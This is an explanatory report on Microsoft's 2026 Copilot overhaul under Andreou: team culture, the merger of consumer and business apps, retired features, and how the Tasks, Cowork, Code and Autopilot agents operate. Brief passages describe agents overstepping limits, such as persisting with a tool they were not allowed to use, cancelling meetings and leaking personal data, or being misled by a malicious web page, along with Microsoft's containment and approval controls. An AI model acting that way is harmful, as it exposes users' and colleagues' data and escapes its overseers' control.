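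### Managing 11,000 people without a long roadmap

In June 2026 Andreou oversaw 11,000 people, more than ten times as many as on his team at Snap. They made up about one in twenty of Microsoft's roughly 228,000 employees, according to CXM (2026), a site about customer experience. The 11,000 figure is from before the October changes, after which Parekh described Lamanna as running Office and Copilot.

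Andreou does not believe in planning far ahead. He told Herrera that the technology now moves too quickly for a six- to twelve-month plan to mean what it once did. Product teams traditionally decide months in advance which features to release and when. If a new model can do something the old one could not, a team that keeps to such a plan may spend half a year on a feature nobody needs any more. But business customers like to know what is coming, because they have to test new software and train their staff.

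He does have fixed goals. He gave Herrera three: a superior chat product, leading model quality without arriving late to the market, and a safe and compliant way to combine different models. In a staff memo that CXM reported in early July, he wrote that Copilot should focus on "real work" rather than on intelligence for its own sake. That aim is more businesslike than the companion he had been promoting nine months earlier, and closer to what paying customers had been asking for.

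For urgent projects, Andreou wants teams to "surge", or work much harder than usual for a limited time. Employees said he favours "10x developers", the industry's name for programmers ten times as productive as their peers. Microsoft has also held hackathons for developers near Seattle, San Francisco and other centres. These methods resemble a start-up's, and they suited Copilot Tasks, which needed a quick first version. But an organisation of 11,000 people can't consist entirely of exceptional programmers, and much of the work on a business product is ongoing maintenance.

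Some of the more striking practices in Fortune's profile may belong to Suleyman's laboratory rather than Andreou's organisation, since Herrera describes the culture of the two together. Laboratory groups locked themselves in offices to program all day, and staff at Microsoft AI used Slack, a rival's messaging service, for much of their communication. Microsoft told Fortune that Andreou's staff all use Teams. Suleyman, rather than Andreou, told about 80 developers in March that the future of software meant fewer people working harder with the help of AI agents.

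### Long hours, burnout and compliance

Current and former employees told Herrera that the new culture effectively requires some teams to work 12-hour days, and that people are burning out. Many feel a daily panic about keeping up with Anthropic and other AI companies. Andreou agreed that world-class AI products need periods when teams "do have to surge", but said the work also has to be sustainable. He gave the example of staff who work intensely from Monday to Thursday and have Friday off for duties at home.

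How much the two accounts differ depends largely on whether teams get that Friday off. Four 12-hour days make a 48-hour week, which many people could manage for a while, but five make a 60-hour week. How often these surges happen also matters. Herrera doesn't say how many teams work these hours, for how many weeks, or whether they get the day off that Andreou described.

Copilot's rivals may demand even longer hours. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reported working more than 90 hours a week during pushes that can last for weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, from August 2026. Foley recalled that Microsoft was also infamous for long hours before the releases of Windows NT and Windows 95, though much less so in recent years. People who joined Microsoft in the calmer period may therefore find the change harder than those who chose to work at a young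 AI company.

Nearly everything known about conditions in Andreou's organisation comes from Herrera's article, and mostly from people Herrera does not name. They are the source of much of the praise as well as the complaints. The Next Web and GeekWire repeated the claims about hours without adding any sources. But GeekWire wrote that Andreou himself was pushing some employees to work 12-hour days, whereas Herrera had attributed the hours to the new culture in general.

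There are some reasons to take the claim about 12-hour days seriously. Herrera's February story for the Wall Street Journal also relied on employees, and Althoff later conceded one of their main complaints. Microsoft also had a chance to respond to the profile. It corrected the detail about Slack, but Herrera reports no denial of the 12-hour days. Some teams therefore probably do work such hours, though it is unclear how common they are.

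Later evidence of discontent concerns Microsoft as a whole. Kanchwala reports in *Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising* that current and former employees circulated an open letter in November 2026 accusing the company of putting AI ahead of workers, customers and its climate commitments. They complained of low morale, heavy workloads and repeated reorganisations. The letter drew attention after Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 staff in four countries.

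Kerr (2026) reported in *Joyless and demoralizing* that the employees also blamed "enforced adoption of AI tools" for making their morale, their work and Microsoft's products worse. Andreou had told Fortune almost the opposite in June, that people who use AI every day feel "more productive, and more capable than ever before". Both can be right about different people, since someone who chooses to use an agent, as he does at weekends, is likely to enjoy it more than someone whose manager insists on it. The letter's complaints were about Microsoft as a whole, though, so we can learn little from them about his own teams.

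The employees' worry about compliance may be more serious for customers than the long hours. Some told Herrera that Copilot teams now work so fast that they risk shipping products that break Microsoft's internal standards. Herrera doesn't specify which standards they meant or report a case in which this happened. The fear is plausible, because a team under pressure to release something is tempted to rush the final checks. A mistake would also hurt Microsoft more than it would hurt a start-up. Analysts quoted in the profile saw Copilot's opportunity in healthcare and finance, where customers choose a supplier partly because they trust it to follow the rules.

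## What was merged, and what was dropped?

Microsoft simplified Copilot in stages during 2026. In the spring it began to remove Copilot buttons from Windows, and in August it started merging the consumer and business apps. On 25 September it presented the super app, which adds coding and agents to the merged app. Andreou led the merger and the super app, but other executives made the first cuts, in products he doesn't run.

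### Windows and Xbox

Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows and devices, wrote on 20 March that Microsoft was "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. An entry point is a button or menu item that opens the assistant. ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* connected the decision with growing pushback from customers. Davuluri published his post three days after Andreou's promotion, so he probably settled on the plan before Andreou had much say in it.

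Xbox followed in early May, when Asha Sharma, its chief executive since February, ended Gaming Copilot on phones and cancelled the planned console version, GeekWire reported. Microsoft had announced the chatbot about fourteen months earlier to coach players and remind them where they had left off. Sharma said she was retiring features that didn't fit Xbox's direction. She wanted to use AI on players' actual problems, such as graphics quality and the difficulty of finding new games.

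Andreou publicly thanked Sharma for her partnership on the removal and then deleted the post, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026). The post suggests that Andreou agreed with Sharma's decision. The site guessed from the deletion that Microsoft was still sensitive about admitting defeat.

### Andreou's July memo

By then Andreou was working on a larger project. At the end of May, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft is building a super app* that Andreou was leading the development of a single app under the slogan "Delivering one Copilot". Microsoft had found that customers disliked switching between its Copilot tools.

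Andreou explained the plan to his staff in an early July memo, which The Information obtained. He wrote that the team had "stripped out what wasn't working", including Copilot Podcasts and Copilot Labs, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. He wanted Copilot to be "optimized for outcomes", and said the app had to earn its right to exist. GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026) said the memo's unwanted features weren't gaining traction.

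In his memo, Andreou seems to have judged features by both popularity and usefulness, which makes it hard to tell why he dropped a particular one. A useful feature may be unpopular because few people know it exists, and plenty of people enjoy a chatbot's tricks without getting any work done.

### How two apps became one

Microsoft published the details of the merger on 13 August and began it that week with a small group of Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. The new app was due on phones and the web from mid-August and on Windows and Mac computers from mid-September.

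In practice, consumers moved into the business app. People with work accounts kept their app, which got a new icon, a new web address and a shorter name, Microsoft Copilot. Consumer app users had to switch to it, and Microsoft told those on phones to download it themselves. Their chats and images moved with them. Their files went to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, where extra space requires a paid plan.

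After the merger, people who had used the Microsoft 365 Copilot app at home without a subscription could chat with Copilot for free. But Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) pointed out that the merger did not change Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. The merger therefore could not fix the poor spreadsheets and slides that business customers had complained about.

The super app took longer. Herrera's sources had expected it by the end of the summer, and The Decoder reported in July that Microsoft planned to release it in August with coding tools and Autopilot agents. On 29 July, Nadella told investors that it would arrive that quarter, which ran to the end of September. In August, Microsoft released the merged app without the coding tools or Autopilot. The super app followed on 25 September, within Nadella's deadline but two or three days after the end of summer.

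On 25 September, most customers could not yet use much of what Microsoft presented. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* that most of the new features were going to an early-test programme and that Microsoft had set no date for their general release. Microsoft 365 Premium and Pro subscribers would get the coding tool later in the year, also as a test. Autopilot would go through a more restricted trial, and its wider release would depend on how testers rated it.

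Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint* that Microsoft launched the three programs inside Copilot at its Ignite conference in November. Nadella had kept his promise to investors, but at the end of September the main change for an ordinary customer was still the merger.

### The features Microsoft retired

The cuts mostly affected people who used Copilot at home. Microsoft's guide to the merger lists retirements without explaining them, so the only stated reasons are the general ones in Andreou's memo.

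| Feature | What it did | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts | Turned websites and documents into an audio discussion between AI voices | Users had until 18 August to download their recordings | Andreou told staff it wasn't working |
| Labs | Offered experimental features for people to try | Andreou's team removed it | Andreou told staff it wasn't working |
| Group Chat | Let up to 32 people share one conversation with Copilot | Users can no longer continue a chat as a group | No specific reason |
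| Deep Research | Searched the web and compiled a long report | Consumers can no longer create new reports with it | No specific reason |
| Mico | Gave Copilot's voice mode an animated character | It left voice mode but should remain in some education features | No specific reason |

Reports differ on what happened to old group chats. GeekWire wrote in August that the threads and messages would disappear. According to Microsoft's guide, each group chat will be kept as a one-to-one conversation with Copilot, but without other people's prompts and images. Microsoft revised some of its published information about the merger, which may explain the difference.

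Deep Research fits Andreou's explanation least well. Gathering sources and writing a report is real work by most standards, and Microsoft evidently still thought the idea was useful, since it offered a similar tool, Researcher. But among consumers, only Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers could use Researcher. People on the cheaper Personal and Family plans could open their old Deep Research reports and save them to Word, but could not make new ones.

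Cost is a likely reason Microsoft moved a useful tool to a more expensive plan, though the company has not said so. Reading dozens of web pages for one request uses a lot of tokens, and Microsoft was short of computing capacity.

### The companion that Mico represented

In October 2025, ten months before the merger, Suleyman introduced the Copilot Fall Release, a package of twelve features, as a step towards an "AI companion" that would help people think and plan. Copilot would remember what mattered to a user, such as a marathon they were training for, across conversations. With permission, it could also search their email, calendar and files. A style called "real talk" would challenge their assumptions instead of always agreeing.

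That month, Andreou presented Mico, a character that gave this companion a face. Microsoft also said AI should be "social, not isolating", and suggested that friends use Group Chat, then called Groups, to make plans in a shared conversation, with Copilot counting votes and dividing up tasks.

GeekWire described Mico as a bet by Suleyman that warmth and personality could win users away from ChatGPT. The reasoning was fairly sensible. The two chatbots ran on similar models, so Copilot needed another way to stand out, and users would find it harder to leave a companion that knew them well.

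In his memo, Andreou made the goal an assistant "optimized for outcomes", which succeeds if it completes the job, rather than a companion, which succeeds if people come back to it and feel that it knows them. Removing Mico and Group Chat took away the most visible parts of the companion and undid work that Andreou had helped to promote.

The reversal was incomplete. Copilot's health feature, also part of the October release, was due to return after a possible interruption during the move, and users can still connect their email and calendar. Suleyman and Andreou differed mostly over whether people wanted a relationship with Copilot. They agreed that time spent with it was a poor measure of its value, since Suleyman had also insisted that Microsoft was "not chasing engagement".

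The experiment didn't really settle that question. Mico and Groups were available only in the United States at first, and Microsoft withdrew them in less than a year. Clippy, by comparison, lasted from Office 97 until Office 2007, though it was off by default in its later years. Consumer Copilot's small audience shows that the companion features didn't rescue it, but ChatGPT's lead was so large that even a well-liked character might have made little difference.

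### A work account and a personal account in one app

People can use the merged app with both a personal account and one from an employer or school, and move between them with an account switcher. Each account has its own chats and files, and Microsoft says data does not flow between them. An employer can't see what its staff do in their personal accounts, and its security and compliance rules still apply to their work accounts.

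When an employee is signed in with her work account, Copilot can look in her work inbox. If she switches to her personal account, it can look only in a personal mailbox she has connected.

A colour cue helps people notice which account they are using. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft began introducing it in August. Office Watch says the app's background changes with the type of account. The colour is only a reminder and does not stop anyone from typing or pasting something.

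This leaves room for a simple mistake. The employee might plan a holiday in her personal account at lunchtime and forget to switch back. An hour later, she pastes a table of unreleased sales figures from a work document into Copilot for help with a chart. Microsoft's barrier prevents Copilot from fetching company data for a personal chat, but she has pasted the data in herself. The figures are now in her personal chat history, outside her employer's controls.

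Her employer may never find out about the leak, because the privacy that protects her holiday plans also covers what she pasted. Security software on her work computer might catch the paste, but Copilot's separation of accounts would not.

Office Watch argues that having both accounts in one app makes this mistake much easier. It was possible before, too, because the two old apps had confusingly similar icons. Nobody has published figures on how often it happened. People can lower the risk by using only their work account to sign in to Copilot on a work computer.

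Petri's *One Copilot to Rule Them All* raised a related concern for administrators. Companies could set separate policies for the work assistant and for Copilot in Windows, and the article asked how those boundaries would hold once a single Copilot served both work and personal life. Microsoft said in August that administrative controls would not change, but GeekWire found one exception. Some organisations had set Recall to ignore the old Copilot app, so that it would be left out of the regular screenshots Recall takes to let users search their past activity. That setting did not carry over to the new app, so they had to apply it again.

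### Has Microsoft given up on the personal chatbot?

On the day Microsoft presented the super app, Bloomberg reported that the company was combining the two Copilots into a product for corporate customers and ceding the market for personal chatbots to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Gestión's *Microsoft cambia el rumbo de Copilot y se enfoca en el trabajo* (2026) carried the report in Spanish. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels*, made the stronger claim that Microsoft had officially withdrawn from the race and would focus exclusively on business.

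Microsoft executives had described a broader product. Nadella said on the July earnings call that the app would serve "both consumer and commercial experiences", as The News International's *What to expect from Microsoft's Copilot 'super app'* (2026) reported. Annie Pearl, a corporate vice president of Copilot, told Herrera in September that Microsoft wanted it to become "an all-in-one productivity suite". She mentioned using it to ask questions, delegate complicated jobs, build software and automate tasks. Some people will do these things at home, but Pearl was describing a tool for getting work done, which is very different from Suleyman's companion.

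People without a work account can still use Copilot. They can sign in with a Microsoft, Google or Apple account to chat, create images and upload files for free. They can also connect their email, calendar and online storage. Microsoft limits free use, and GeekWire reported that some people would reach the limit sooner than before the merger. A Microsoft 365 subscription raises the limits and adds agents and longer tasks, but both individuals and companies must pay extra for the most autonomous features.

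Microsoft therefore still has a personal chatbot, so Developpez.com's "exclusively" is wrong. Bloomberg's claim that Microsoft is ceding the market is more convincing. A company trying to catch up with ChatGPT's free service would be unlikely to tighten its own free limits or remove the features it had built for friends to use together. The consumer app was also far behind, with 38.5 million monthly users in July compared with ChatGPT's billion, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by GeekWire. Herrera also concluded that Microsoft was aiming its most capable technology at business customers.

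The retreat had begun before Andreou took over. In early October 2025, weeks before Mico appeared, Microsoft announced that it would fold Copilot Pro, its paid chatbot for consumers, into a more expensive version of Microsoft 365. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Folds AI Service Into Office in Bid to Take on ChatGPT* (2025) explained that the company was betting on Office's popularity to help it compete. So Microsoft was already giving up on selling a personal chatbot as a separate product while it was promoting Copilot as a companion.

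Microsoft no longer tries to sell a separate paid chatbot to consumers. In December 2026, however, it began letting businesses buy Copilot without a Microsoft 365 subscription, according to Hale (2026) in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365*. Microsoft apparently thinks Copilot can win business customers without Office.

*Microsoft Unifies Copilot*, an analysis by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, argued that people come to depend on a product when they use it throughout their lives, and that a Copilot used only in the office would remain "one tool among many". This is plausible for a chatbot that employees choose for themselves, but less so for business software, which a company can buy for its staff whether or not they like it. Microsoft Office became a habit for many people largely because their employers used it. The merged app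 still allows personal use, since employees can add their personal accounts alongside their work ones.

Andreou's group has also kept what it learned from consumer apps. The executive leading development of the unified app told Bloomberg that smartphone apps had given people high expectations of the software they use at work.

It is less clear what became of Copilot Tasks, the consumer agent that helped Andreou win his promotion. Microsoft did not list it among the retired features, but Herrera's description of the super app mentions chat, coding and Autopilot without naming Tasks. Microsoft's guide reserves "complex multi-step tasks" for people with a Microsoft 365 subscription. Cowork and Autopilot can do similar work, so they may have replaced it. Meanwhile, Meta has had early success with Muse, a personal agent app for consumers. Its uses include ordering food, which is how Andreou had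 tested Copilot Tasks.

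## How do Copilot's new agents work?

Copilot Tasks, Copilot Cowork, Code and Autopilot serve different customers, but they share a basic design. In each, a language model works through a job in a loop, using tools that the surrounding software provides. They differ mainly in what starts the loop, what the agent can access, and when it has to ask a person before continuing.

### The harness

A language model can only produce text. It can write an instruction to open a spreadsheet, but other software has to open the file. Programmers call that software a harness. The harness gives the model a goal, a list of tools and a running record of the job that serves as its working memory.

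Suppose a manager asks an agent which customer spent the most last quarter. The harness sends the model her question and descriptions of the available tools, such as file search and a spreadsheet reader. The model outputs a request to search for the quarter's sales. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. The model then outputs a request to read one of the files, and the loop continues until it outputs an answer instead of another tool request. The model can also output a question for the manager, for example if two files show different totals.

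A long job has many steps that can go wrong. If each step works 98% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, a 30-step job succeeds only about 55% of the time. If the agent could fix half its failures along the way, the success rate would rise to about 74%. So a good harness has to help the model recover from mistakes as well as give it tools.

On 28 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending one harness across its Copilot products. Customers who build agents in Copilot Studio already knew it as the GitHub Copilot harness, and Microsoft renamed it the Microsoft Copilot harness to reflect its wider use. Microsoft also published results from internal tests comparing agents on the same tasks using this harness and Copilot Studio's Standard harness.

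Agents passed more tests on the Microsoft Copilot harness than on the Standard one, by 10.8 percentage points with an OpenAI model and 22.1 points with an Anthropic model. The biggest difference came after a tool failed. Agents on the Microsoft Copilot harness kept trying to solve the problem in 84–91% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% on the Standard harness, and were more than seven times as likely to get the failed tool to work later. This persistence helps when a website is briefly down, but is less desirable when the tool failed because the agent wasn't supposed to use it.

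The new harness called the model nearly twice as often, but the net cost of processing input fell by 15–21%. Microsoft attributes the saving to better caching, or reusing earlier work on text that hasn't changed. Caching suits agents because the harness resends much of the same record to the model at every step.

Microsoft ran these tests on its own product, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test would be. Customers also can't tell from the gains how often an agent will succeed. A 22-point improvement could raise the success rate from 30% to 52%, which is still poor, or from 70% to 92%.

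Microsoft's claim that changing the model had little effect on the pass rates seems a little overstated. The two gains differ by 11.3 points, so if the same two models ran on both harnesses, their pass rates must have differed by more than five points on at least one harness. But the harness did matter more than the model in these tests, which is good news for Microsoft because it builds the harness itself. A better model may have been the quickest remedy when Lamanna turned to Anthropic in 2025, but these results suggest that better software around the old model might have helped too.

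### Work IQ

An agent also has to find the right information. A search of a large company's files for "forecast" may return hundreds of documents, and a model that reads the wrong one will produce a confident report with the wrong numbers. Work IQ is the software layer that selects a company's information for Copilot and its agents. Microsoft's *From idea to deployment* (2025) introduced it as a combination of data, memory and inference.

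The data come from emails, meetings, files, chats and calendars. According to Microsoft's training page *Explore how Cowork works*, Work IQ connects them with signals about how people work, such as whom they collaborate with and what they have been doing recently. If the manager met the finance team yesterday to discuss a forecast, those signals could help Copilot choose that file over an older one with a similar name. Copilot should use only material that the company's permission settings allow.

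Memory means keeping useful details from one session to the next. For example, Microsoft's new features for November include memory in Copilot Workspaces, shared spaces where a team and Copilot work on a project together (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot can now retain people's working preferences and recurring instructions there, so they don't have to repeat them.

Microsoft 365 customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week, according to Jared Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). Spataro argues that giving a model access to all this isn't enough, because it also has to filter out what is irrelevant. He is right about the problem, but he is also Microsoft's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, so his claim that Work IQ gives more accurate answers than ordinary software connections needs independent support.

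### Copilot Tasks

Copilot Tasks, the consumer agent, starts only when a user gives it a job. The user can run the job immediately, schedule it for later, or set it to repeat. Microsoft said at the launch that the agent works in the background on its own computer and browser, so it doesn't take over the user's screen.

On a website, the agent clicks, scrolls and types much as a person would, and it may take screenshots to understand the page. The user can watch and take control at any point. Copilot doesn't take screenshots while the user is in control, but Microsoft warns that the first screenshots after the user gives back control may include whatever the user typed. The agent can also create files and use email or online storage that the user has connected.

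It asks for approval, or hands over control, before it does any of the following:

- pays for something
- gives personal information to another website
- contacts other people
- deletes files, cancels subscriptions or changes account settings
- submits anything sensitive, such as a health form or a government document

Copilot normally asks for approval when it is about to act, but for a scheduled job it may ask for the necessary permissions during setup so that the job can run unattended later. Some of the uses Microsoft suggested at the launch, such as automatically rebooking a hotel when the price drops, depend on this. But it also lets people approve a transaction before they know its exact terms. For example, a traveller who approves rebooking at a lower price might not want the cheaper room if it can't be refunded.

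A task ends when the agent has delivered its result or the user stops it. It may also stop at a website that blocks automated visitors or requires a new sign-in, and the user then has to take over. Microsoft warns in its instructions that Tasks may not do well at advanced document layout, although in its launch announcement the company had suggested using Tasks to turn a mailbox into a "polished slide deck".

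That announcement also assured people, "It's not autopilot. It's a copilot". About three months later, Microsoft introduced a category of agents called Autopilots.

### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork does similar work inside a company. Microsoft developed it with Anthropic, using the technology behind Claude Cowork, according to *(Co)work in Progress*, a Microsoft employee's running log of releases (ilyagrebnov, 2026). A user describes the result she wants, and Cowork divides the job into steps and shows its progress as it works through them.

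Cowork can also start a job without a new request. Employees can schedule one, such as a digest of action items every morning, or set a trigger. For example, an account manager can tell Cowork to act whenever a particular customer emails her about a contract renewal. It will then summarise the thread, look up the customer's history and draft a reply.

Most of this happens in Microsoft's cloud, in a sandbox closed off from other systems, so a job continues after the employee shuts her laptop. But when Cowork needs to use a website, such as a supplier's billing site, it uses the Edge browser on her computer, which has to stay awake until the job is done.

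Cowork can write and send emails, post in Teams, manage a calendar, search the company's files, and create documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It uses skills, which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of work. According to Microsoft's documentation, the preview version has 13 built-in skills, and each user can add up to 20 more by saving text files in OneDrive. Plugins connect Cowork to other systems, including Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and accounting. Some plugins only read data, while others can also change records.

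Cowork normally pauses before sending an email, posting a message, scheduling a meeting or sharing a document, and shows the employee what it is about to do. The employee can approve that action, cancel it, or choose "Always allow", which also approves similar actions for the rest of the conversation. The preview documentation first says that users approve every action, but later limits this to important or sensitive ones. The later description is more realistic, because employees would not want to approve every search.

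"Always allow" lets Cowork send twenty similar messages without asking each time, but the employee gives permission after seeing only the first and could miss a mistake in a later one. When a trigger starts a job, Cowork prepares drafts for approval by default, though users can allow it more freedom.

Employees can pause a job, which lets Cowork finish its current step first, or interrupt it, which stops Cowork in the middle of the step. They can also send a correction while Cowork is working, and it will adjust its plan when it reaches the message. Unless stopped, Cowork continues until it finishes, fails or needs an answer.

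Microsoft added two larger features in November, both as early tests. Cowork can now divide a complicated job among several subagents, or helper agents that work at the same time. If asked to compare five competitors, it can research them all and combine the results in one brief. This should save time, although the brief will also include any mistakes the subagents make. The other feature uses Work IQ to suggest jobs worth delegating, such as preparing for the next day's customer call. An employee still has to choose a suggestion before Cowork starts.

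Microsoft has also tried to improve Cowork's presentations, which can now use a company's official PowerPoint templates, colours and fonts. That should save people from restyling slides, though it won't make the figures on them more accurate.

### Code

Code is for people who need a small piece of software but can't write it themselves. According to *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026), they describe an app, a dashboard, a tracker or an automated process in ordinary language, and Code writes the program using the same underlying technology as GitHub Copilot. The program runs in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do if it is faulty. A company can then host the finished app in its own tenant, the separate space it administers in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft released Copilot Managed Runtime, a service for hosting and managing such apps, at the Ignite conference in November.

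Code therefore leaves behind an ordinary program, which the other agents usually don't. When Cowork prepares a report every Monday, a model works through the job again each time and may do it slightly differently. A program applies the same calculation every week without needing a model to run it, so it is a better choice for routine arithmetic.

But a faulty formula will also give the wrong answer every week, and someone who can't program probably can't find the fault by reading the code. It is sensible to test the app on old figures whose right answer is already known.

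### OpenClaw and the origin of Autopilot

Autopilot began with OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose code anyone may inspect and change. OpenClaw runs continuously, remembers what it has learned about its owner and acts on their behalf. People can run it on their own machines and choose which AI model it uses. It became popular early in 2026, and Andreou experimented with it.

In an interview that Microsoft published, Omar Shahine, a longtime employee, describes building a personal assistant called Lobster on OpenClaw in his spare time. Lobster had its own email address, arranged travel and sent his family reminders. He divided it into three agents with different tools and security settings, and within eight weeks he had nine. After he showed Lobster to a group at Microsoft, the company put him in charge of bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft 365.

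Jakob Werner, a Microsoft engineer, had meanwhile built a desktop agent, known internally as Clawpilot, that was inspired by OpenClaw. Thousands of Microsoft employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks. Werner joined Shahine's team, and Microsoft (2026) introduced the result as Scout at its Build conference on 2 June. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) also reported that Scout was built on OpenClaw. Microsoft renamed the agent Autopilot in September.

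An always-on agent with access to a company's email and files can do a lot of harm. Werner gave the example of an agent that cancels a meeting and sends its owner's personal information to everyone on the invitation. Andreou said at the September launch that the freedom that makes these agents useful also makes them "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin".

Microsoft's main change was to put the controls outside the agent. Scout ran in a container, a closed package of software that Microsoft treated as untrusted. The agent's identity, its access keys and the company's rules stayed outside the container, and Microsoft's software checked every use of a tool and every network connection. The agent might still attempt something harmful if a malicious web page misled it, but it couldn't simply give itself more access. Microsoft also screened and signed the software packages that went into Scout,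 and gave each agent its own account in the company's directory.

Microsoft also gave some of this work back to OpenClaw. It said it was contributing a way for organisations to check whether their copy of OpenClaw meets their own security requirements. OpenClaw has since been developing an enterprise version. In November, *Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (rquickenden, 2026), a technology blogger's account of Ignite, described that version as early software meant for internal pilots.

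Shahine once told ChatGPT that his children were 17 and 13, and a year later it still had those ages stored. He concluded that an agent needs to forget as well as remember. Werner built a system in which memories fade if the agent doesn't use them and become stronger if it does.

This should keep the agent's memory from filling up with trivia, but it doesn't quite solve Shahine's problem. If the agent often used the children's ages, it would remember them more strongly even after they were wrong. It might also forget a contract that renews once a year, because nobody mentions it for eleven months. To handle both cases, the agent would also need to know which facts change with time and which matter even if they rarely come up.

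### How Autopilot works

A user gives Autopilot a name, a role and a goal, such as keeping a project on schedule. It can then act without a new request each time. It runs in the cloud with its own memory and workspace, and colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a person. Scout could connect to chats, email, calendars, contacts and files, and could reach the user's browser and local files through a desktop app.

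Autopilot overlaps with Cowork, which can also watch for messages and work on a schedule. But Cowork usually has a particular result to deliver, while rquickenden describes Autopilot as taking on a responsibility for days or weeks. Cowork also acts as the employee who gave it the job, while Autopilot acts under its own name, so a company can tell its actions from the employee's.

Microsoft says sensitive actions "can require" a person's approval, which suggests that each company's rules determine when approval is needed. In a demonstration at Ignite, an Autopilot called Sebastian prepared 40 replies to Teams messages, sorted them by priority and queued them for its user to edit. This arrangement is cautious, but at 30 seconds per reply, checking the queue would take 20 minutes, and a user in a hurry might approve most of it unread.

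A Cowork job such as making a presentation ends when the work is ready, but an ongoing responsibility such as monitoring a project has no obvious end. People will have to remember to end or change the duties they hand over to Autopilot, especially because Microsoft charges for it by usage.

### An example: the weekly sales report

This illustrative example uses only functions described by Microsoft or in Constantin's report. On Monday morning, a sales manager asks Copilot in Chat how last week's sales compared with the target. Chat gives her a short answer. She then asks for a full report for her team, and Copilot recommends moving the job to Cowork. She agrees, and Copilot transfers it.

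Cowork collects the figures from Dynamics 365, puts them in an Excel workbook, makes a few slides and drafts an email to the team. It pauses before sending the email and shows her the text, which looks fine. But when she opens the workbook, she finds that Cowork has added sales in euros to sales in dollars without converting them. The approval step gives her a chance to catch this, but she would miss it if she read only the email.

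She tells Cowork to correct the total and then approves the email. To avoid the same mistake next week, she saves the currency rule and the layout she likes as a custom skill called "weekly-report". She also schedules the job for every Monday at nine.

After a few weeks, she notices that her regional managers explain their missed targets in long email threads that nobody can follow. She asks Code for a simple tracker where each manager can enter a reason and a plan. She tests it with made-up entries, asks for a clearer date field, and has the company host the finished app in its tenant.

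Finally, she assigns an Autopilot to keep the weekly review on schedule. It reserves time in her calendar for preparation and collects the material she will need. If a regional manager promised an explanation by Thursday and hasn't sent it, the Autopilot drafts a reminder for her to approve.

She has now delegated nearly all the routine work, but she sees much less of it. She found the currency mistake in the first week by checking the workbook herself. By the tenth week she may look only at the reminders, and if the sales team starts recording deals in pounds, she could easily miss the resulting error. She would be wise to keep checking a few figures by hand.

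She might also have been better off without Autopilot, since the scheduled Cowork job already delivers the report and the tracker already collects the explanations. Autopilot is worth adding only if she spends a lot of time chasing people.

### What customers could use by December

*Microsoft wants to make Copilot the 'new OS for work'* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Nadella used the Ignite conference, which opened on 17 November, to present Copilot as a new operating system for work. Many of the new agent features went only to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme.

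| Product or feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Home, which combines Chat and Cowork | Generally available since Ignite |
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside Copilot | Generally available since Ignite |
| Cowork for work and school accounts | Generally available since the summer |
| Cowork for personal accounts | Preview, with an eligible Microsoft 365 subscription |
| Cowork's subagents and suggested jobs | Frontier only, since November |
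| Copilot Managed Runtime | Generally available since Ignite |
| Code | Frontier only at Ignite, with general release due in December |
| Suggestions and memory in Workspaces | Frontier only in November, with worldwide release due in December |
| Autopilot | Started reaching Frontier customers on 17 November |
| Copilot Tasks | Still in preview in August |

Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 separate features in Microsoft's announcements at the conference. Only 76 were generally available, and 51 of those were for developers and customers of Azure and related services, rather than people who work in Word or Excel. Another 109 were in preview or limited to Frontier. The site advised readers to believe in a Copilot feature when they could see it on their own screens.

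Code shows why that advice is reasonable. In September, Microsoft said Code would be broadly available "in the coming weeks" (Millward, 2026, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*). Seven weeks later, at Ignite, Spataro made the same promise.

Autopilot has taken longer still. Some Frontier customers could try an experimental release of Scout in June, but they needed a GitHub Copilot licence and special settings from their administrators. The version with its own cloud workspace was due to enter a private preview at the end of September and began to reach Frontier customers in mid-November. By 5 December they had had access for less than three weeks, which is very little time to judge an agent meant to manage a job for weeks.

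## How are the agents kept within a company's rules?

In September, Andreou called agents' autonomy "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". He also called it the "hallmark of an amazing, long-running agent", as Constantin reported. IT administrators decide which files and programs each employee can use, and have to explain what happened if data leaks. They can usually predict what an ordinary program will do, but an agent chooses its own steps, so they have to set its limits without knowing exactly what it will try.

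Nadella was blunter in March, when he told a technology conference in San Francisco that he couldn't launch OpenClaw, the open-source agent from which Autopilot grew, because people would see it as "Microsoft launching a virus", according to Kahn. He also called it "a fantastic innovation". OpenClaw was useful only if its owner gave it access to systems, data, payment details and passwords, the same access that attackers use malicious programs to get. People who try it at home mostly risk their own data, but employees who run it at work also risk their colleagues' and customers' data. Nadella asked the Copilot team for a version with the security that businesses expect, which Andreou described to Kahn as "what a win looks like here".

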